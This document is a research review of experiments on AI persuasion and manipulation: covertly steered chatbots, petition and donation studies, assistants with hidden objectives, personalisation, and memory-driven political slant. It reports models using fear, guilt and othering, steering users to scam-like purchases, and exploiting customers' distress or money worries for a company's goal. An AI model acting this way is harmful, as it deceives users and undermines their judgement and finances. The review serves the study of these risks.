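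Akbulut and colleagues judge influence by whether it bypasses or weakens the capacity to reason. Whether persuasion through large numbers of claims does this depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little weight. More claims may make a listener more likely to hear the one argument that matters to her. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases the person is reasoning, though perhaps from bad information, while in the third she is relying on a shortcut that a persuader can exploit.

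There is some evidence against the shortcut explanation. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster, but the AI's effect faded no faster than the humans' did. However, true and false claims had about the same influence, which suggests that people were not checking them. Replies of almost 300 words that arrive within a second do not encourage checking, and few people could have checked much in a 14-minute conversation.

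Arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as Rand concedes in Waldron's account, and every model in these experiments argued for one side. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle's commentary on the two papers of December 2025, extends this concern to democracy, arguing that people can follow the better argument only if they have reliable information about many positions. Someone alone with a chatbot hears no opposing advocate, as a court would, and has only her own objections, each of which the model can answer.

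The EU's Code of Practice avoids most of this difficulty because it names persuasion alongside deception as a means and applies when beliefs have been distorted on a large scale. A model that left millions of voters with several new false beliefs each would meet that description, whether or not any of the philosophers' accounts classed it as manipulation. Because the listeners could not tell which claims were false, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that accuracy will depend less on the listeners than on the people who train, instruct and supervise the model.

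## How AI influence turns into decisions and actions

Opinions come in degrees, but most decisions are yes or no, so a shift in opinion changes a decision only when it takes a person past the point where they would choose differently. The woman whose support for congestion charging rose from 30 to 42 would probably still have voted against the charge. Acting also requires people to give something. Signing a petition takes a name and an email address, donating takes money, and a bad investment can take a great deal of it. Many people never act on opinions they have held for years, so a persuader can sometimes change what they do without changing what they think.

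Experimenters who want to measure decisions attach a cost to the choice. They usually promise participants a small bonus and then offer them a chance to give some of it up. In some experiments the money really goes to a charity, while in others participants believe they are spending their bonus and learn afterwards that they were not. The second method still tests whether people are willing to give up money, as long as they believe the cost is real. It also lets researchers offer things that do not exist, such as an invented investment fund that nobody has an opinion about yet.

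### Nine studies with apparent costs

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India). After giving their final opinion, participants received two requests, one free and one that seemed to cost money.

In the policy studies, participants were asked to sign a petition, which was free, and to donate part of a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180 to a civic group that the researchers had invented. In the finance studies, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the British version, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to talk to a financial adviser about following the plan with their own money, and could stake an extra £1 on it, believing that the £1 might double or halve. In the health studies, they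 chose between a stronger and a gentler supplement for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of three to seven days.

About a third of the participants, the control group, saw only the one-sided information cards. In the finance studies, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other, in the style of stock analysts. Everyone else talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which always had a covert goal, such as moving money into the risky fund. Under "explicit steering", its instructions also called for manipulative techniques, to imitate an operator who sets out to manipulate customers. Under "non-explicit steering", its instructions ruled out deception, to imitate an operator whose instructions look harmless and merely name a goal.

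### How to read the results

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an action are the number of people who took it divided by the number who did not. Among the finance participants whose cards argued against their first choice of fund, 153 switched to the other fund and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Among those who talked to the explicitly steered model, 327 switched and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI did only as well as the cards, and a ratio below 1 would mean it did worse.

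The share of people who switched was 35% with the cards and 65% with the AI. That is less than double, so the figure of 3.44 does not mean that more than three times as many people switched. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
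| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Free commitment (petition or adviser) | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In the policy studies, both versions of the model changed more participants' minds than the cards did and led more of them to sign. About 40% signed after explicit steering and 39% after non-explicit steering, compared with 34% in the card group. The share who donated rose from 12% to 15%, which could be due to chance. In finance, the share who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 62% under explicit steering and to 60% under non-explicit steering. Requests for an adviser rose slightly, but this could also be due to chance.

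On these figures, the model changed people's opinions more than their actions. Among people who initially held the opposing view, explicit steering raised the share who switched sides by about 30 percentage points in finance and 18 in policy. It did not raise the rate of any action in any subject by much more than 10 points.

The measures of action have weaknesses, though. Asking for an adviser may show doubt as much as commitment. The £1 stake could double but at worst lose half, which is a good bet at even odds, and half of the card group took it without help from an AI. The petition always matched the side the participant ended up on, and the researchers counted signatures for the model's side. Some of the extra signatures therefore presumably came from more people being on that side, rather than from a greater readiness to act.

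The AI was least effective on health, a result that Google DeepMind's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), also reports. Explicit steering got more people to switch supplements than the cards did (55% against 46%), but it had no clear effect on requests for advice or on spending. The model given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues offer two possible explanations other than people being harder to manipulate about their bodies. The cards were unusually persuasive in health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. The model also conversed poorly about health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards on medical topics. When given only a goal, it scored 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and participants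 found it more repetitive in health.

Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a clear difference, while fewer than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US did. Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment in policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. These comparisons pool all participants in a country, including those who saw only cards, so they show how readily people there changed an answer or gave up a bonus, but not whether AI influences Indians more than Britons. They are still a reason not to assume that UK results will hold in India.

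### Manipulating more often without persuading more people

Akbulut and colleagues searched the model's replies for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
- appeals to guilt
- "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad traits to an out-group or unfairly blaming it
- pressure to conform to what other people do
- false promises of a reward
- false urgency or scarcity
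- doubt about the user's environment, such as the news media or the people around them
- doubt about the user's own perception, memory or abilities

The search for manipulative cues covered only the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model had a goal to reach but was instructed not to deceive. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt.

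The counts are rough because another AI model judged the replies. This judge was right about 95% of the time on examples that experts had chosen as clear. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed some of the hard cases agreed with the AI judge slightly more often than chance would predict, but agreed with laypeople no more often than chance. People disagree about how much fear is too much when warning someone of a real danger.

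Cues were far more common when the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, appearing in 64.5% of the model's replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. When the model was only asked to help a simulated participant decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. The rates were probably higher because simulated participants behave differently in conversation from real ones, so studies that don't recruit people may not measure manipulation accurately.

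If the cues were what persuaded people, the explicitly steered model should have persuaded many more of them, because it used the cues more than three times as often. In the policy studies, it had no detectable advantage on any of the four outcomes. In finance, it did better on one outcome, with 49% of participants strengthening their existing preference, compared with 42% under non-explicit steering. The main exception was health, where 55% of people switched under explicit steering and only 41% under non-explicit steering. But nobody counted cues in the health conversations, and participants there also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable and more helpful, which may explain its advantage.

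Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that contained othering or doubt about the environment. This is weak evidence about which techniques work, because the researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number. A model may also appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped.

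Propensity is therefore an unreliable guide to efficacy. A developer who counted only manipulative replies could pass a model that rarely manipulates but still changes people's choices. Measuring only choices would miss the process harm to everyone subjected to the model's failed attempts to frighten them.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions and real charities, whereas no real organisation gained a signature or a donation from the DeepMind studies. Its two experiments drew 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 spent an average of seven minutes arguing for a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of mother pigs. They had instructions not to reveal that they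 were trying to persuade. A signature counted only if the participant went to the petition form, entered a name and email address, and submitted it.

Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Both figures are well above the five to seven points in the DeepMind policy studies, but the control groups differed. The control group here had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling and had heard no case for the petition, whereas DeepMind's had just read a one-sided case.

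The first experiment also measured whether participants would give money and effort. Persuaded participants gave an extra 8p on average, or 4.9% of their bonus, to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let that organisation keep money they had raised rather than redirect it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In a dull task where up to 100 clicks earned money for the cause, they made only 2.3 extra clicks, and this effect was no longer reliable when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. A conversation that persuades someone to sign a petition may therefore do much less to persuade them to take on tedious work for the same cause.

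Most surprisingly, the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between opinion change and signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. These correlations compare conditions, not individuals, so they don't show whether people whose opinions changed were more likely to sign. A moderate relationship could also easily have gone undetected, because there were few conditions to compare and the strategies' effects on signing were fairly close together, between 16.2 and 23.7 points.

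There is stronger evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, as in the earlier experiments on political attitudes, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed more in conditions where participants felt they had learned more (a correlation of about 0.86 in both experiments), but perceived learning had no clear relationship with signing.

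Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason when they split the participants by their starting views. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. Supporters who have not yet signed do not need more evidence. A study that measures only attitudes can therefore miss an effect on behaviour completely, because a committed supporter who signs after the conversation may give the same rating before and after it.

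The strategies that worked on supporters range from helpful to questionable. One got people to decide when, where and how they would act, which is hard to object to when they already want to act. It raised signing by 21.2 points. Another, "commitment escalation", drew people into a series of small verbal agreements until signing seemed the only consistent thing to do, and raised signing by 20.6 points. A third had people imagine how they would feel if they failed to act, which is close to an appeal to guilt. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from a model that could use any of the strategies. As in the DeepMind studies, the choice of technique mattered less than one might expect, and the researchers think the main obstacle to influencing behaviour this way may be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

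### Raising money against professionals

After measuring attitudes in three studies comparing AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in a fourth and final study. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each held text conversations of about ten minutes in which they tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the same charity. The researchers told the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

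The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. These increases are worth about 21p and 7p per person, so the AI was more than three times as effective. It persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might drive giving, from emotion to specific plans. Because the AI was rated higher on all of them, the ratings may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced and be weak evidence of how the AI persuaded people.

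The canvassers had to type, whereas canvassing normally relies on a voice and often a face, so they may not be at the same disadvantage on the doorstep. The 7p return was modest for canvassers paid £140 an hour. People were also donating up to £1 from a bonus they had only just received, which is very different from setting up a monthly direct debit.

In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this new decision. The first donations had still gone to the charity, though. Unlike an opinion, which leaves little behind when it fades, a decision to donate has a practical effect that remains after the feeling that prompted it has gone.

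### When the assistant works against the user

The donation study measures influence but not harm, because giving a pound to a children's charity is a good use of the money. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI assistant could lead people to options that were plainly bad for them in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication, an online clothes shop) or emotional problems (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend, criticism at work). Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that resembled an online scam, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. For the quarrel, they were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

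Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with an assistant built on GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative assistant had a hidden objective that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics.

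With the manipulative assistant, people shifted to a harmful option in about 61% of purchases and 42% of emotional situations. With the neutral assistant, they did so in 12.8% of emotional situations. For purchases, Sabour and colleagues report 28.3% in their results and 35.8% in their abstract, but the gap is large either way. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of tactics made no measurable difference, with rates of 59.6% for purchases and 41.5% for emotional situations. The list may have made the assistant more conspicuous, since 29% of shoppers who used that version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the objective.

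Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. This fits the DeepMind finding that extra manipulation often did not increase influence, but the assistant without the list was also told to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions and to consider the weaknesses that went with the user's personality, which it knew from a questionnaire. The measure of harm is also broad, because it includes people who moved from one bad option to another. The neutral assistant gave good advice, so part of the difference comes from people not getting that advice rather than from anything the manipulative assistant added. Only 5% of shoppers moved to the good option with the manipulative assistant, compared with 32% with the neutral one.

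Larger shopping experiments found similar effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose products in a realistic online store. When the researchers told an AI to promote sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% when an ordinary search page displayed those products prominently and 26.8% when a chatbot listed them first without promoting them. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from the AI's active promotion. These figures show that promotion changed what people chose, but not whether it left them worse off, because a sponsored product is not necessarily a bad one.

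### Harm that researchers may not cause

Nobody in these experiments lost more than a few pounds, and most lost nothing. Researchers therefore have to infer serious harm from small stakes, and it is hard to tell whether the results overstate or understate the risk. People may be much more careful with their savings than with an imaginary £1,000. But the experiments may also have left out the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, for good reason, and the DeepMind studies did not cover companionship, romance, mental health or the targeting of vulnerable groups.

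Studies may overstate AI influence because paid participants stay to the end of conversations that a bored user would leave. DeepMind's policy participants also could not leave their browser window during the study, because the researchers did not want them to discover that the non-profits were invented. Outside a study, a donor can look up the charity, and an investor can ask a friend or wait until morning. Studies may also understate influence, because a real manipulator can return the next day with everything it learned the day before, and a single conversation with a stranger cannot reproduce the trust that builds up over months of use.

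Debriefing protects participants, but it also means that researchers cannot see whether a false belief about a fund leads to a second bad investment and then to a loan. DeepMind's participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on what had really happened. Sabour and colleagues told theirs which options were best and why. King's summary describes the DeepMind materials as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but it is safer to rely on his caveat that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King also writes that the company is still looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

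Even a perfect experiment of this size would miss rare disasters. Each condition in the DeepMind studies had about 1,100 people per topic, which is enough to detect a shift of several percentage points in an average. If conversations with an AI led one user in 10,000 to lose their savings, a sample of that size would probably not include a single case, but a product with 100 million users would produce 10,000.

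## How influence is fitted to the individual

Personalisation means adapting a message or answer to what a system knows or infers about the person receiving it. A chatbot that does this can give better advice, but it can also put more pressure on the people most likely to give in.

Suppose a woman asks her bank's chatbot about savings accounts at six in the morning and mentions that she has just finished a shift. The system can infer other things from this, perhaps that she works in a hospital and is tired. It combines these facts and guesses into a profile, which it uses to choose an argument (this account needs no attention), a tone (brief and sympathetic) and sometimes a time, such as the day after payday. If she ignores the point about convenience and asks about fees, the system adds a worry about fees to her profile and uses the updated profile to write its next message.

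Commercial chatbots already collect the information needed for such a profile. ChatGPT has a *memory*, a store of notes from past conversations that it uses in later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes, donated by 80 users who had requested their data from OpenAI under EU privacy law. ChatGPT had saved about 96% of the notes without an explicit request, although the researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and may have missed some. About half the notes contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure in career decisions. For 35% of participants, ChatGPT had stored something about their health, although under OpenAI's policy it should do so only if the user asks. These percentages are approximate because another AI model sorted the notes.

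A system can also infer things about a person that nobody has told it. For example, a note about someone's job gives it a clue to their politics. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which sets out a way to audit AI agents, cites an analysis of résumés and voter records that places college professor among the most Democratic occupations in the United States and real estate broker among the most Republican.

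There is slight evidence that personalisation makes people say more, which would make the profile grow faster. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a control group's had neither. Participants in every group revealed more personal details as the days passed, and the number rose fastest in the group whose chatbot had the summaries. The difference was small (an average of 3.34 details against 3.04 in the control group) and fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups gave similar answers when asked how much they had disclosed, so people may not notice that they are telling a chatbot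 more.

### Matching, answering and exploiting

People use the word "personalised" for three quite different activities. The bank could *match* its message to the woman's demographics or personality, for instance by advertising a low-effort account to all night workers. It could *answer* her stated reasons, by telling her the fees when she asks. Or it could *exploit* a vulnerability. If she mentions that she is behind with the rent, the chatbot might tell her that someone in her position needs to act now, and sell her an expensive loan.

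Answering a customer's question about fees with true information is rational persuasion because it gives her something to weigh. Using her debt to hurry her is manipulation because the pressure works by weakening her judgement. Matching a message to the person can be either rational persuasion or manipulation. Late opening hours are a real reason for a night worker to choose a bank, but a party scene in a phone advert doesn't give a sociable person a better reason to buy the phone.

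The effect of answering a person's objections is hard to isolate in experiments because every conversational model does it. A chatbot without information about a participant's age or politics still replies to her objections. When researchers compare it with a chatbot that also has her profile, they measure only what the profile adds.

### Why experiments on tailoring disagree

Early results suggested that matching worked well. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 write iPhone adverts for people with particular personality traits. The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred an advert written for extraverts over one written for introverts. The researchers found the same pattern for openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had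 tailored the adverts to personality made no clear difference.

In the most demanding of these tests, 320 people each saw only one phone advert and one speech about the climate. They still rated a message as more effective when it matched their personality or politics. But they did not report being detectably more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician, so the effect on spending is uncertain.

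Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether personal data made opponents more persuasive in live debates. They assigned 900 Americans to argue for ten minutes against another person or GPT-4 on questions such as school uniforms. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was also instructed to use them "astutely". When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two humans without personal data. When GPT-4 did not have them, the odds were 21.9% higher than in those human debates, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the facts did not make human opponents measurably more persuasive.

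The well-known figure of 81.2% compares a personalised AI with an unpersonalised human, so it mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of being GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal facts isolates the effect of tailoring. The paper originally reported that difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04 (the probability of a difference at least this large if tailoring had no effect). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the estimated gain of 48.7% has a plausible range from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to tell whether tailoring helped a great deal or not at all.

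Other researchers have repeated the misunderstanding. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data and reports a consensus that personalisation is decisive. The study can't test whether personalisation is decisive, because it personalises the messages of every AI model it tests.

There was no consensus that personalisation makes messages more persuasive. In the largest study of 2025, the British experiments on political persuasion, personal information added less than half a point. An earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute also found that political messages tailored to demographic traits were no more persuasive than generic ones. Only one study in the review by Hölbling and colleagues explicitly tested personalisation, so the argument rests mostly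 on a few experiments.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results may conflict because researchers personalise in different ways, using anything from a person's starting opinion to a list of demographics. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz similarly objected that the Oxford experiment's "simple sociodemographics" were too limited compared with psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) conceded that their model had tailored its messages only slightly and that richer data might work better. But they pointed out that election campaigns have voters' age, race and party, but rarely their personality scores. They also noted that they had measured changes in attitude, whereas several studies cited against them had not.

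The baseline probably matters at least as much as the data. Matz's participants mostly chose between a message written for people like them and one written for people unlike them, so a preference for the first could mean that a good match helps or that a bad match hurts. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) separated these effects in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* by adding generic messages. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short posts asking for money for cancer charities and could give away a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some fitted a very different person.

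In the second experiment, readers rated the AI-written posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness when the posts were tailored to them, 4.94 when they were generic and 4.55 when they were tailored to somebody else. Tailoring looks useful when compared with the mismatched posts, but it gave no advantage over the generic ones.

Donations were less consistent. In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts, counting human-written and AI-written ones together, received an average of 13.7% of the bonus each, against 11.1% for generic ones. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI-written posts both times, so the change must come from the new human writers, the new participants or chance. The gain was worth about a quarter of a cent per post. Ratings and donations can also diverge when a chatbot's manner changes instead of its facts. *Sensed but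 Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality altered trust and empathy but did not consistently alter donations.

Message length may explain some of the remaining conflict. Salvi and colleagues restricted GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and with so little room, choosing an argument to suit the person may help. A model that can make 25 factual claims in one conversation is likely to include the relevant one even without tailoring. These experiments were not designed to test this explanation, but it fits the evidence that the number of claims drives persuasion.

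Richer data and more time do not automatically make a chatbot more influential. In the five-day DeepMind study, participants felt closer to the chatbot each day whether or not it was personalised. In a task where accepting a bad suggestion could apparently cost them a bonus, people with a personalised chatbot accepted impossible suggestions no more often than the control group. In an unplanned analysis, those whose chatbot had a memory did accept plausible suggestions slightly more often.

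On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the control group. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, only an instruction to personalise, so the instruction itself may have put people off. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know somebody too soon feels presumptuous. The gap narrowed over the week. The chatbot gave advice with no hidden goal, so the study can't show how much a manipulative chatbot could influence people over the same five days.

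Together, the experiments suggest that giving an already persuasive model a few demographic facts about a person makes it at most slightly more persuasive on average. They don't show how much a detailed psychological profile would help a persuader who has months to use it.

### What ChatGPT told voters about the 2026 midterms

Personalisation can also change political information when nobody has asked for persuasion. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) audited ChatGPT between 31 October and 3 November 2026, in the last days before the US midterm elections. Most audits send questions to a model through a programming interface, with no user history. The Princeton team instead recruited 160 people in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races, and asked the questions through the participants' own accounts.

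Participants installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice and a single pair of answers could differ by chance. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told which answers had used memory.

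With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The shift was 0.11 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, though the Republican figure alone could be due to chance. Turning memory on moved the answer at least a point towards the user's party in 19% of comparisons and at least a point away in 14%. The slant is therefore small compared with how much the answers already vary.

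The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. For Democratic users, for example, memory reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first, from 56% to 48%. A user who saw only her own answer would be unlikely to notice this shift. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate, and the team found no difference in the political leaning of the sources or in the tone used about candidates.

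Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 people from the same states between 11 and 14 November, after the election. The slant towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, close to the first figure but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). ChatGPT now named a best-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, but it did so equally often with memory on and off, so personalisation doesn't explain the change. The questions had changed from whom the user should vote for to whom they should have voted for, and the team can't tell whether the past tense or the end of the election made ChatGPT less cautious.

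Both sets of results are preliminary, and the team warns that the numbers may change. Answers given with memory off may still be personalised, because a model can often see the user's name and approximate location. More importantly, the audits measured answers, not their effect on readers, so they don't show that anyone changed a vote. An answer that favours the party a person already supports seems more likely to reinforce their choice than to reverse it.

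The audits also don't establish why memory has this effect. Memory may make a model more likely to agree with its user. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, found that their wording was more deferential and agreeable when memory was on, for users with very different backgrounds. If the same tendency affects political answers, two neighbours could receive slightly different accounts of the same rally even though no one intended to influence either of them.

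### Customers who mention distress or debt

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models would use a customer's troubles against her. In one example, an airline owes a customer either a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. She tells the airline's chatbot that she is very short of money and asks which to choose. One model recommended the refund all 20 times it was asked. When the airline's hidden instructions were to promote the voucher, the same model recommended the voucher and gave her lack of money as the reason.

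The method first finds which of two options a model recommends when it has no goal, then makes the other option the goal. The customer's message contains one sentence about her situation. She may say that she is very anxious, money is tight, she doesn't understand the subject or she has nobody to talk to. A matched message says the opposite, for instance that money is not an issue. Two AI judges decide whether each reply uses her situation as a reason or as pressure to take the company's option, decide at once or stop asking others. A reply that only expresses sympathy does not count.

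Jiang and colleagues then calculated whether the goal increased this behaviour more for vulnerable customers than for others:

targeting = (rate for anxious customers with the goal − their rate without it) − (rate for calm customers with the goal − their rate without it)

Subtracting the increase seen with calm customers removes the ordinary sales pressure that everyone receives. Across the nine openly available models, targeting was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for lack of money. It was −3.4 points for lack of knowledge, which means models exploited ignorance less than they exploited a customer's claim to know the subject. Having nobody to talk to made no clear difference. Of the 15 models, 12 used distress or money worries to support the company's goal.

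The models adapted their tactics to what customers disclosed. They usually promised anxious customers relief and told customers short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. They often presented themselves as someone to rely on when a customer had nobody to talk to. When instructed to hide the goal and sound neutral, the openly available models pushed it less often and stopped targeting distress, but they targeted money worries about as much as before.

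Differences between models suggest that developers can prevent some of this. The newest Gemini model in the test had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for lack of money. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's option, and GPT-5.4-mini pushed it less on people who were short of money than on others. In one case, GPT-5.4-mini advised a customer who was short of money against paying for the seat selection it had been told to sell.

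The scenarios were invented, each exchange had only one reply, and no real customer read the replies. The study shows that many models will attempt exploitation, a process harm, when a company gives them a goal, but it doesn't show how often those attempts succeed. Sabour and colleagues showed that an assistant with a hidden objective can change people's choices. Neither study shows whether people in debt give in more often than people with savings.

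The four disclosures also leave out grief, old age, illness, disability and ethnic origin, although EU law prohibits AI systems from exploiting some of these vulnerabilities. The debate experiment gave GPT-4 each person's age, gender and ethnicity, but its 50 debates in each of 12 conditions were far too few to show whether the model was more persuasive with older people or with a particular minority. The Princeton audits compared Democrats with Republicans. Researchers could adapt Jiang's matched messages to these groups by changing only the customer's age or diagnosis and comparing the replies. To find out whether the replies cause more harm in one group, they would still have to measure what people in that group decide.

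### What an average can hide

In the largest study, personalisation produced an average gain of 0.43 points. This could mean that everyone moved 0.43 points further, or that one person in 100 moved 43 points further and the other 99 did not respond to the tailoring. Nothing suggests that the second is true, but both would produce the same average.

An ordinary experiment would struggle to tell them apart. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points either way, so an average gain of 0.43 points would be too small to detect. Comparing only recently bereaved participants doesn't solve the problem. If they make up 2% of the sample, each group contains about 20 of them, and the margin of error grows to about 15 points. Researchers would have to deliberately recruit many more bereaved people, which is hard to justify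 in a test of manipulation.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In Jiang's results, the average effect across all four disclosures is only about 3 points because lack of knowledge pulls it down, but the effect on customers who are short of money is three times as large. The harm may be even more unequal, since losing £200 to a bad purchase can annoy one customer and make another miss a rent payment, even if the chatbot influenced them equally.

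Most experiments on tailoring give every participant a persuader and measure how much a profile improves its message. A manipulator can also use the profile to decide whom to approach. If one person in 100 is highly susceptible and the system can identify that person, the average effect on the other 99 doesn't matter to the manipulator. This selection can happen without a human planning it. According to Jiang's review of earlier work, Williams and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to win approval from users learned to target those most open to manipulation.

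## Influence that users do not notice or that nobody intended

The models that learned to target the people most open to manipulation had no instructions to do so. Such influence is hard to spot because users see an ordinary answer. It may push them in a direction that nobody chose, or one chosen by someone who stays hidden.

### A slant that comes from training

Any summary of a historical event puts some facts first and leaves others out. A model's habits of selecting and ordering facts come from its training text and post-training, and its developer may not know about them. A reader who asks for one summary has nothing to compare it with, and checking the facts won't reveal these habits if the facts are right.

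In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a slant affects readers. Their 1,912 American participants read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's account. Others read a summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told either to act as a historian and teacher or to write from a liberal or a conservative viewpoint. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

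People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and those who read the ordinary AI summaries averaged 3.57, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations. The average was 3.67 for the deliberately liberal summaries and 3.36 for the conservative ones. The unplanned slant in the ordinary summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberate liberal slant.

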